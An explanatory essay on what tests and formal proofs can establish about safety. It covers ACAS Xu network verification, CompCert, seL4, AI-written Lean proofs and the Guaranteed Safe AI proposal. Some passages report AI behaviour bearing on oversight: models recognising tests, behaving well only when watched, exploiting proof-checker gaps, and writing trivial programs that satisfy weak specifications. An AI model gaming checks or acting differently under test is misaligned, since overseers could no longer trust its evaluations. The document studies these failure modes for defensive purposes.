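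The claim could hold only for a limited time. Phuong and colleagues extended it only to immediate successors within four months, and Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are working to build some of the abilities whose absence it relies on. A model that understands its own situation and plans well is more useful. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon about a year and a half after the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro that DeepMind tested. In its safety report, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google says it "cannot rule out" that the model, without protective measures, is approaching the company's threshold for stealth and situational awareness. Mowshowitz adds that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did.

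Google's current rules treat a model that reaches none of the thresholds as an acceptable risk because it should lack the necessary abilities. Phuong and colleagues made the same kind of argument. Google can still widely deploy a model that reaches the threshold for stealth and awareness, but the company must show either that its protective measures make the remaining risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to be inclined to cause significant harm. The second option again raises the question of a model's aims, which the 2025 safety case was designed to avoid.

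## ACAS Xu: proofs about a small neural network

Anyone who thinks sixteen tests are too weak to support a safety claim may want a proof instead. Researchers have proved properties of trained networks, and their standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

Engineers first built ACAS Xu around a lookup table that lists the best advice for each combination of sensor readings. The table needs over two gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for an aircraft's certified computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it using less than three megabytes in total. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for proving properties of such networks and applies it to this early prototype.

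Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Four are gentle or sharp turns to the left or right, and the fifth is "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is necessary. The system has 45 of these networks and chooses between them based on its previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will be at the same height.

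Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient, for much the same reason Dijkstra gave. Five inputs of 32 bits each allow up to 2^160 combinations, or about 10^48.

### Ten properties

A property here states that for every input in a certain range, the scores satisfy a certain inequality. The Reluplex program looks for an input that breaks the property, which would show that the property is false. If Reluplex can show that no such input exists, the property is proved. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, and the table describes seven of them.

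| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided | 110 hours |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | All proved | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
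| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a sharp right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a sharp turn | 1 | Undecided | Ran out of time |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was a gentle left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

The ten properties produced 171 questions about individual networks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in five. The reported times add up to about ten days.

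In 35 of the 36 refutations, a network gave "clear of conflict" the worst score although the intruder was far away. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, and this behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the property was too strict. The remaining refutation exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table, but simulations had already revealed it, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. In this study, the search for proofs found no new fault that anyone wanted to fix, but it did produce 130 positive results about every input in a range. No number of simulations could have established these.

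### A proof about two units

The units in these networks apply an operation called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. A network with two such units is enough to show how a proof works:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1),

where x1 and x2 can each be any number from 0 to 1. Suppose someone wants to prove that y is never more than 1.5.

If x1 is 0.8 and x2 is 0.3, the first unit outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0, so y is 0.5. A tester could try a million pairs and never see a value above 1. But there are infinitely many pairs, so these tests don't rule out a value above 1 at a pair the tester didn't try.

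One way to cover every pair at once with little computation is to track the range of each quantity. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is correct, but it leaves open whether y can exceed 1.5. The range is too wide because the two units can't both output 1, since the first is positive only when x1 is larger and the second only when x2 is larger. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" when they overestimate ranges this badly, though it finds that they work well in practice.

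Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If x1 ≥ x2, the second unit outputs 0, and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If x1 < x2, the first unit outputs 0, and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. Every pair belongs to one of these cases, so y ≤ 1 for every pair.

One can follow this argument without knowing what the network is for or why training gave it these weights. Dijkstra expected proofs to come from programmers who had designed a mechanism to be understood. A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, can treat the weights as numbers in a set of equations. It is therefore sometimes possible to prove things about a system whose inner workings nobody understands, as long as the equations are few enough to solve.

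### Why the cases multiply

Each unit is either on, passing its input along, or off, outputting zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network's output is a sum of multiples of the inputs, and standard methods quickly find its largest value. But each additional unit can double the number of combinations to check. The two units in the example have four combinations, although they can't both be on, and they are both off only when x1 equals x2. With 300 units there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

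Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids such explosive growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. In practice, a verifier can often skip nearly all the cases. Reluplex starts with a trial solution that may break the on-off rule at some units, then repairs those units one by one. It splits the problem only when the same unit has needed repair five times. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, the ranges often determined the state of all the others. The most time-consuming property in the table took about 1.5 million splits across all the networks, far fewer than 10^90.

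Proofs about small regions are much easier. For one input, Reluplex needed six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in each of the five numbers would alter the advice. For changes of up to 0.1 it needed four hours.

### Collisions that the properties allow

Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advice. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analysed the complete loop, in which a network gives advice, the aircraft turns, and a network gives new advice a second later. The analysis favoured the system by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed at once, and the intruder flew straight ahead at a constant speed. It counted a collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other at the same height.

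Their method is a form of exhaustive testing. They round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them, which leaves a finite number of inputs. Then they work backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time, running the networks to see which earlier positions could have led to it. If no path leads back to a moment when the aircraft were out of range of each other, the rounded system is safe. The method only runs the networks, so their size and design don't matter. But it works only for systems with a handful of inputs, and a language model has far too many possible prompts.

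When Bak and Tran tried to prove the system safe at all speeds, they found collisions within a minute. They replayed these on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the aircraft is slow and the intruder fast. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, about ten nautical miles away, but the turn doesn't prevent the collision. In another, more worrying encounter, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into that path.

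The 2017 proofs are compatible with these collisions. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead under the stated conditions. This excludes one bad answer in one kind of situation, but it doesn't guarantee that the networks advise a turn in the right direction, advise it early enough, or give consistent advice a second later. A proof that rules out collisions also needs equations for how the aircraft move, and it applies to real aircraft only to the extent that those equations are accurate.

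Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe with the aircraft's own speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. However, this doesn't show that the original networks are safe at those speeds, and the analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer between checks, so they could pass very near each other without the analysis detecting it. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the method to continuous time.

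They also compared their search with random testing, in a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. When both aircraft started at the same height, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, so random testing would also have shown that the system was unsafe. When they started at different heights, the average was only 0.07, so about 93 percent of such batches would contain no collisions. The system's own aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of the collisions from these simulations, but the backward search found a collision at 964.

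Avoiding every collision may be too strict a standard, because, as Bak and Tran point out, no system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that manoeuvres to cause a collision. Engineers therefore usually measure how much a system reduces the total number of near-collisions. A system can do well on that measure and still steer an aircraft into a collision that would not otherwise have happened, as in the encounter where the aircraft turned back.

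### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers analyze networks using exact arithmetic, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) illustrates the difference with the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which is exactly 1. A computer using the common double-precision format can't store 2^53 + 1, so it rounds this down to 2^53, subtracts, and gets 0. If it subtracts 2^53 before adding 1, it gets 1. A network's computation consists largely of long sums, and their results can likewise depend on the order in which a chip adds the terms.

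Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. A verifier had certified that small changes to certain inputs could not alter a network's answer, and they found small changes that did. They also designed networks that caused a different kind of verifier to give wrong results.

Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It regularly measures the accumulated rounding error and corrects its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee them, so the 130 proofs are, strictly speaking, very good evidence rather than proofs.

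Dijkstra's remedy was to list the properties of the machine that a proof needs. This is harder here because the list would have to include how the hardware rounds and the order in which it adds numbers. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers either model the rounding accurately or allow for the largest error it could cause, and some now do so. Rounding errors are usually tiny, so a property that holds by a wide margin will probably survive them. In the two-unit example, y would have to be wrong by 0.5 to break the limit of 1.5. A property that only just holds is much less secure, particularly if someone searches for inputs where it fails.

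### Provers in 2026

Verifiers have become far faster since 2017. An annual competition tests them on standard problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 problems and refuted it in 47. The set includes the property about sharp turns that Reluplex could not settle. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines improved range calculations with case splitting, solved 94 percent of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition.

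One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches around the highest and lowest outputs it finds, and declares that a property holds if no output in the range between them would violate it. Its author describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox answered 157 of the ACAS Xu problems without a recorded error, and its only two wrong answers in the competition were about networks that generate images. A thorough search can be right nearly every time on networks with five inputs, but sampling covers the input space much more thinly as the number of inputs grows.

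The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 properties set for this network. Each property requires the network to keep classifying one picture correctly when certain pixels, from a single pixel in some properties to all of them in others, change by a limited amount. The network is about 10,000 times as large as one from ACAS Xu, but the proofs cover only small changes to 18 pictures.

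Other problems involve checking whether a network's estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life stays within an expected range, or whether a larger input always gives a larger output. Some now include the closed loop that Bak and Tran found missing, for small systems with two to six variables. In one, the controller steers a simulated quadrotor, and a second network, trained to approximate its flight, replaces the equations of motion.

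Frontier language models are far larger than VGGNet16. One with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times as large. Language models also use transformers, which are harder to verify than VGGNet16's design. The competition's main transformer benchmark has two image classifiers, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their makers simplified them to make them easier to verify, and they label only about 60 percent of test pictures correctly. An image-generation benchmark includes transformers and has networks with up to 68 million parameters, but these networks have only five inputs.

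Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. In one benchmark, a classifier trained in this way labelled 84 percent of small test pictures correctly, and the winning verifier could prove that 66 percent would still be labelled correctly after any tiny change to the pixels. For changes four times as large, the figures were 57 and 35 percent.

Any such proof depends on the verifier being correct, and verifiers have bugs like other software. Eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or that they couldn't back up, and the winner gave one. The organisers catch such errors partly by testing the programs on problems with known answers, but this doesn't always work. On the transformer benchmark, a program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner reported 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT got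 full marks. But the benchmark's makers had removed pictures for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose a faulty verifier. ACT may really be better at transformers, though it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every program to output a proof that others can check.

### No formula for a harmless answer

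Even a verifier that could handle a trillion parameters would need a property to prove. Properties are easy to write for ACAS Xu, since "directly ahead" is a range of angles and "never clear of conflict" is an inequality between scores. Nobody has such a formula for "this picture shows a dog". Researchers who verify image classifiers instead start from a picture that a person has labelled and try to prove only that the label stays the same when the picture changes slightly.

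Whether an answer is harmless depends on what it means, who reads it and what they already know. The same paragraph about a pesticide's toxicity could protect a farmer or help a poisoner, and several answers that are harmless on their own might be dangerous together. A language model outputs a sequence of tokens, and no known inequality separates harmless sequences from harmful ones. Starting from a labelled example doesn't help much either, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewording can preserve it.

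The competition's safeNLP benchmark shows how far researchers have got with text. It uses two small classifiers of about 4,000 parameters each. One detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, treated as a point in space. Each box in the benchmark is the smallest that contains the points for a sentence and a set of generated rewordings with the same meaning. The verifier had to prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the right class. The best programs proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

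These results are hard to translate back into statements about sentences. A misclassified point in a box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may land outside a box that passed. The proofs also don't cover the language model that converts the sentences into numbers.

A developer could instead make the property precise by using a second network, a classifier, to define what counts as harmful, and then try to prove that the language model never writes anything the classifier flags. The image-generation benchmark already works this way. One network draws a picture of a car at a requested distance, another estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier proves that the estimate is close to the request. This shows that the two networks agree, but the car could still look nearer or farther to a person. Likewise, a proof that a language model never triggers a classifier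 would not show how much harmful text the classifier misses. Developers would have to estimate that by testing the classifier.

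## CompCert and other verified software: faults that proofs left

Proof has got much further with ordinary software, because programmers can pick a task with an exact description and write the program so that they can prove it correct. The best-known example is CompCert, a compiler that the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy developed for the programming language C. A faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program.

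### What CompCert's proof covers

A compiler's output should do what the original program specifies. To make this requirement precise, CompCert's developers described mathematically what each construct of C and each machine instruction does. They then proved that, for every C program with a definite meaning that CompCert translates, the machine code behaves in a way the C program allows. They checked the proof with a proof-checking program called Coq.

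The condition about meaning is necessary because the C standard doesn't define what every program does. For instance, it doesn't specify what happens when a program reads past the end of an array, so a compiler may do anything with such a program.

CompCert works in three stages. The front end converts the C text into a simpler form, the middle end rewrites that form to make the program faster, and the back end produces instructions for a particular processor. In early versions, the proof started partway through the front end, so the trusted base included the part before that point, along with both mathematical descriptions and Coq. It also included the step that prints the instructions, the assembler that turns them into binary code, and the compiler used to build CompCert itself.

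### Random programs for eleven compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) searched for faults in CompCert and ten other compilers. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program does calculations and prints one number that summarizes the results. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran each version and compared the numbers. If two numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote showed which.

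With this method, nobody has to work out what a random program should print. It would miss a fault that all the compilers shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. The hard part was generating programs with only one possible meaning. The C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and 52 more cases in which a compiler may do any of several things. If a program depended on any of these, two correct compilers could produce different output from it.

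Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 faults, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, the version of GCC in one release of Ubuntu Linux produced code that evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

The compilers' own test suites had missed these faults. Many of the faulty lines had presumably run in those tests, but not under the combination of conditions that made them fail, since adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's suite raised the share of lines it exercised by only 0.45 percentage points.

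CompCert also produced wrong code at first. Six of its faults were in the unproved part of the front end. One made a program evaluate −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Two other faults came from a gap in the description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for a 16-bit number, but the description set no limit, so CompCert sometimes used a number that didn't fit, and the assembler rejected the instruction. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

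By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time spent testing it. It lacked the middle-end faults that Yang and colleagues had found in all the others.

Testing and repair also greatly improved LLVM. In an experiment with a million random programs, version 2.4 translated about 7.5 percent of them wrongly, and version 2.8 only about two in a million. But LLVM's developers had been repairing the faults that Csmith exposed, so a low failure rate on Csmith's programs is weaker evidence about other C programs. For example, Csmith never generates recursive functions, which CompCert's proof covers. CompCert also lacked some useful features of C, however, which left fewer places for faults. CompCert's record is strong evidence that proof worked for the parts it covered, but only moderate evidence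 that it would work as well for a compiler as large as LLVM.

### Sixteen faults in three proved systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of the same data on several computers and uses a protocol, a set of rules, to keep the copies consistent even if one computer crashes or messages arrive late. The researchers read and tested the code, and spent more than eight months looking for protocol faults. They found none in the protocols but 16 elsewhere.

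| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a system to carry out the same request twice |
| Tools used for the proof | 3 | A tool reported success although the program searching for the proof had crashed |
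| Protocols | 0 | |

Most of the faults in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about its environment. Verdi's code relied on a single read from the network returning a whole request, and Chapar's relied on the network never losing or duplicating a message. Another fault involved code that Coq had generated from a proved program. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of stack memory, a limit that the proof did not cover. Dijkstra accepted this kind of gap when he proved programs correct for an ideal machine.

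IronFleet prevented duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the altered program still passed the proof check. A bank using such a program might make the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness didn't include carrying out each request exactly once, and added a comment to the code to make this clear.

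The fault in IronFleet's build tool was more serious for the proof. The tool read only the first line of the results, which counted the errors found, and missed a later line that reported a crash. The package also contained incompatible libraries that made the proof-searching program crash. As a result, the tool could accept any program, even one with a false assertion.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of fault reports for four widely used systems without proofs, and found 12 protocol faults. They don't compare total faults, because these systems are much larger and have many more users. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Derek Jones (2017) objects that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other methods at the same cost. Neither study makes that comparison. Yang and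 colleagues estimate that finding each fault with Csmith cost less than $1,000, so a developer with a limited budget might reasonably start with testing.

### The assumptions of seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a small version of the program at the core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers have published an unusually detailed account of their trusted base, the parts of the system they assume are correct without proving it. The original proof (Klein, 2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, management of fast temporary memory and hardware were correct.

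For some processors, seL4's proofs no longer assume that the compiler is correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, automatic tools now check that the binary code matches the C code. This check should catch compiler errors of the kind Csmith found. The remaining assumptions include the following:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, are correct.
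- The hardware works as the mathematical model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- No device that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, overwrites the kernel.
- The developers have thought of every condition under which the kernel's own use of memory stays normal. The proof checker can't tell whether they missed one.
- The logic is consistent, and the proof checker handled this proof correctly.

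seL4's developers consider the last of these much less likely to cause trouble than the others. They also make one assumption they know to be false. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel through which information could escape, but it omits timing. A program might still work out a secret from how long an operation takes.

An explicit list of assumptions reduces what a reviewer must examine from many thousands of lines of code to a few specific claims. Verdi's faults suggest that people should then test those claims, because several of the assumptions that failed were simple to state and easy to test. The list can't include what users expect but nobody specified, and the seL4 project warns that its proved properties may not capture all such expectations. Some of the listed assumptions must also be about the physical world, and there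 are far more of these when the specification itself is about the outside world.

### Programs and proofs written by AI

Formal proof is still rare, largely because it takes much more human work than programming. AI models could do much of this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine language models could write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program met it, using three languages designed for such proofs. Models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

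| Language | Tasks solved by the best single model | Tasks solved by at least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The tasks were small, usually needing fewer than 100 lines of code. The models dated from 2025, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the program already exists and the model only has to get it through the checker, the best result had risen from 68 to 89 percent in little more than a year. A newer test, in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), is closer to real work because the model has to repair incomplete proofs within an existing Lean project, using the project's definitions and leaving the specification unchanged.

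A sound proof checker rejects wrong proofs, but a model can still give it a correct proof of the wrong specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers by hand and found that about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 percent had specifications that software had translated badly from another language. The models wrote trivial programs where weak specifications allowed them. The researchers also had to block tricks such as making the checker assume something false, from which any conclusion follows.

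Much AI-written software has no proof. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile several large, widely used programs, but nobody is proving it correct. Csmith's results are a reason for caution, since GCC and LLVM could compile such programs too and still had hundreds of faults.

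AI agents wrote a proof for lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. This theorem alone doesn't show that lean-zip makes anything smaller, because it would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged both times. Lean (2026), a set of slides from the language's developers, gives a later form of the theorem in which the user sets the size limit.

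In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the blogger kirancodes describes testing lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Claude ran the search, and he removed the theorems and documentation so that it wouldn't know about the proofs. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the search found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but found two faults in places the proofs didn't cover.

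The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, with the extra 24 used for bookkeeping. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum exceeds the 64-bit limit and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and copies data past the end of them. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this. Every proof about a running Lean program depends on the runtime being correct, and the fault was in every version of Lean 4 at the time.

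The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which the agents had never proved anything about. This code doesn't check the size that a file lists for its contents. If the listed size is several exabytes, the program tries to reserve that much memory and crashes.

Kirancodes compares these results with Csmith's, since both searches found faults only outside the proved code. But the absence of memory errors is weaker evidence for lean-zip's proofs than it looks, because Lean prevents most such errors in any program, proved or not. The tools Claude used mainly detect crashes and memory errors, so they might have missed data that decompressed to the wrong contents.

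A fault reported in September 2026 let Lean accept a proof of a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text string. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returned nothing, but its compiled version returned the whole string. Lean lets proofs use the results of compiled code, so the security firm could derive a contradiction from this mismatch and use it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

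The core of Lean's proof checker was not at fault. Anyone who asked Lean which axioms the proof used would have seen an extra one that required trusting the compiler. Trail of Bits found the fault while using an AI model to review code, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might find and exploit a similar gap. Running important proofs through several independently written checkers, of which Lean's developers list at least four, protects against a fault in one checker, but not against a specification that omits something.

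### What a proof adds to a clean test

Someone who tests a proved program starts with better odds that it has no faults. Let f be the probability, before testing, that the program has a fault, and suppose that such a fault would cause a failure with probability r in each run. After n independent runs without a failure, the probability of a fault is

f(1 − r)^n / (f(1 − r)^n + 1 − f).

Suppose f, the probability of a fault before testing, is 90 percent for an ordinary program and 10 percent for a proved one, and that a fault would show up once in a thousand runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the probability of a fault is about 31 percent for the ordinary program and about half a percent for the proved one.

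The proof matters even more for rare faults. If the fault shows up only once in a billion runs, 3,000 clean runs leave both probabilities almost unchanged, but the proved program still has a 90 percent chance of having no fault and so never failing. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a claim of very high reliability needs evidence from before the test runs, and a proof can supply it.

In 2012 Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby applied this idea to systems with a backup, such as a reactor with two ways of shutting down. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1 percent chance that the simpler backup has any fault. Then the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million, even if a faulty backup would fail every time the main system did. Multiplying two failure rates would require the much stronger assumption that the systems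 fail independently.

The 10 percent and 1 percent in these examples are invented, and the real figures are hard to estimate. Fonseca and colleagues give one reason the real figures could be low. A fault in proved code survives only if there are two errors, one in the code and one in the specification or the checker, and the second happens to hide the first. However, Fonseca and colleagues found five faults in specifications and tools, and a handful of proved systems is too few to give a reliable percentage.

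The proof also has to cover the part that might fail. lean-zip's proofs did not make a fault in its archive reader any less likely, so testers should concentrate on parts that the proofs don't cover. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that test the connecting code, specifications and proof tools without retesting the proved code, and the tools detected 13 of the 16 faults. Testers also shouldn't take the right answers from the specification they are checking, because they would repeat its errors. Csmith could expose CompCert's mistakes about C because it compared CompCert with other compilers.

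Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of work, combined testing and proof in 2026 on Linux code rewritten in Rust. It used random inputs to compare how different versions behaved, then proved in Lean that the new code has no undefined behaviour. The proof doesn't rule out the code running forever, so testing is still needed for that.

An AI agent could be the main system in Littlewood and Rushby's calculation, and a small proved program could be the backup, deciding which files the agent can open. Tests would estimate how often the agent tries to open a forbidden file, and the proof would make it unlikely that the program ever allows this. This works for files because a developer can list the forbidden ones exactly. The program would not stop the agent from doing harm with the files it is allowed to open.

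## Guaranteed Safe AI: proof relative to a model of the world

To rule out that kind of harm too, a proof would have to cover the effects of the agent's actions on the outside world. Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how anything the AI system might do would affect the world. A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. They call a system with all three Guaranteed Safe AI.

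A guarantee can allow some risk. The verifier can also give an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification, or an estimate of that limit that gets closer to the true value the longer the computer runs. Formally, a specification ψ takes a policy π (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model m, and assigns them a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. For a car, the number might be the probability of a collision on one trip. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system passes if the result is in a permitted range.

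Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. One kind of automated red-teaming is at level 4, and only levels 8 to 10 provide strong guarantees. A test method can reach level 8 if it comes with a formula for how much of the space of possibilities it has covered so far, so testing, as well as proof, can provide strong guarantees on their scale.

### Two cars on a motorway

One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a rulebook where some rules take priority over others. Its world model describes the car's own parts, the other road users, the road, the weather and what people want. Experts would write some of this model, and a program would learn the rest from data. Dalrymple and colleagues don't carry out a proof for this car, but a much simpler version with invented figures shows how the components fit together.

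Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour). The specification is that the rear car never hits the front one. The world model makes three assumptions:

- The front car can lose at most 8 metres per second of speed every second.
- The rear car starts braking within half a second of the front car.
- The rear car then loses at least 6 metres per second of speed every second.

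If the front car brakes as hard as it can, it stops in 30²/(2 × 8), or about 56 metres. The rear car travels up to 15 metres before it brakes and up to 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres while braking, or up to 90 metres in total. The rear car is therefore safe if it starts at least 34 metres behind. If the front car brakes more gently, the rear car has more room, so this proof covers every way the front car could brake, including patterns no tester would think of.

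The driver can be a neural network that nobody understands. A small program could check each of the network's commands and brake whenever the gap is about to become too short for the current speeds. The proposal doesn't depend on how developers built the AI, as long as everything it does has to pass the verifier. It also doesn't matter whether the network can recognise a test, because the same check applies in real traffic.

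A real proof would also need assumptions about how accurately the car measures the gap. Nobody can define exactly how a car looks to a camera, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers can define safety for the whole vehicle even if they can't define correctness for the part that recognises objects.

Now suppose the front car hits a fallen tree and stops almost at once. The rear car may need its full 90 metres to stop, so with a gap of 34 metres it can crash. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the front car was false.

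### A million miles without intervention

Dalrymple and colleagues want more than tests because deployment may differ from testing. For example, a system may recognise tests and behave well only during them. Inputs also drift over a long deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume this will happen, because powerful AI would itself create new situations.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" concedes that quantitative tests can do much to support a safety case, which can rest on empirical evidence, theory or both. Testers can set stronger limits on the risk of failure by searching for failures, randomly varying the conditions in a simulation, or testing components separately. If a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle at most once in 1,000 times, and their misses are independent, both will miss it at most once in a million times. A better theory of how neural networks generalise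 might let developers extend test results to a wider range of inputs.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' simplest example, a car drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit is about three failures per million miles, and the car would need to drive three million miles without a failure to lower that limit to one per million. "Probably" is defensible, because someone who began by thinking all failure rates equally likely should now be 63 percent confident that the rate is below one per million. But that is far from the high assurance they want. The proof about following distance required no driving, but someone still has to show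 that its assumptions are true.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials who assessed the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station had detected the rising moon, which the radar's designers had not allowed for.

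In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argues that a proof of the station's software would probably not have prevented the false alarm. He points out that programmers write both a program and its specification in terms of some model of the world. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree, which he would rather call "relative consistency" than correctness. Whether the model fits the world is a separate question, and he thought nobody had a theory of how to answer it.

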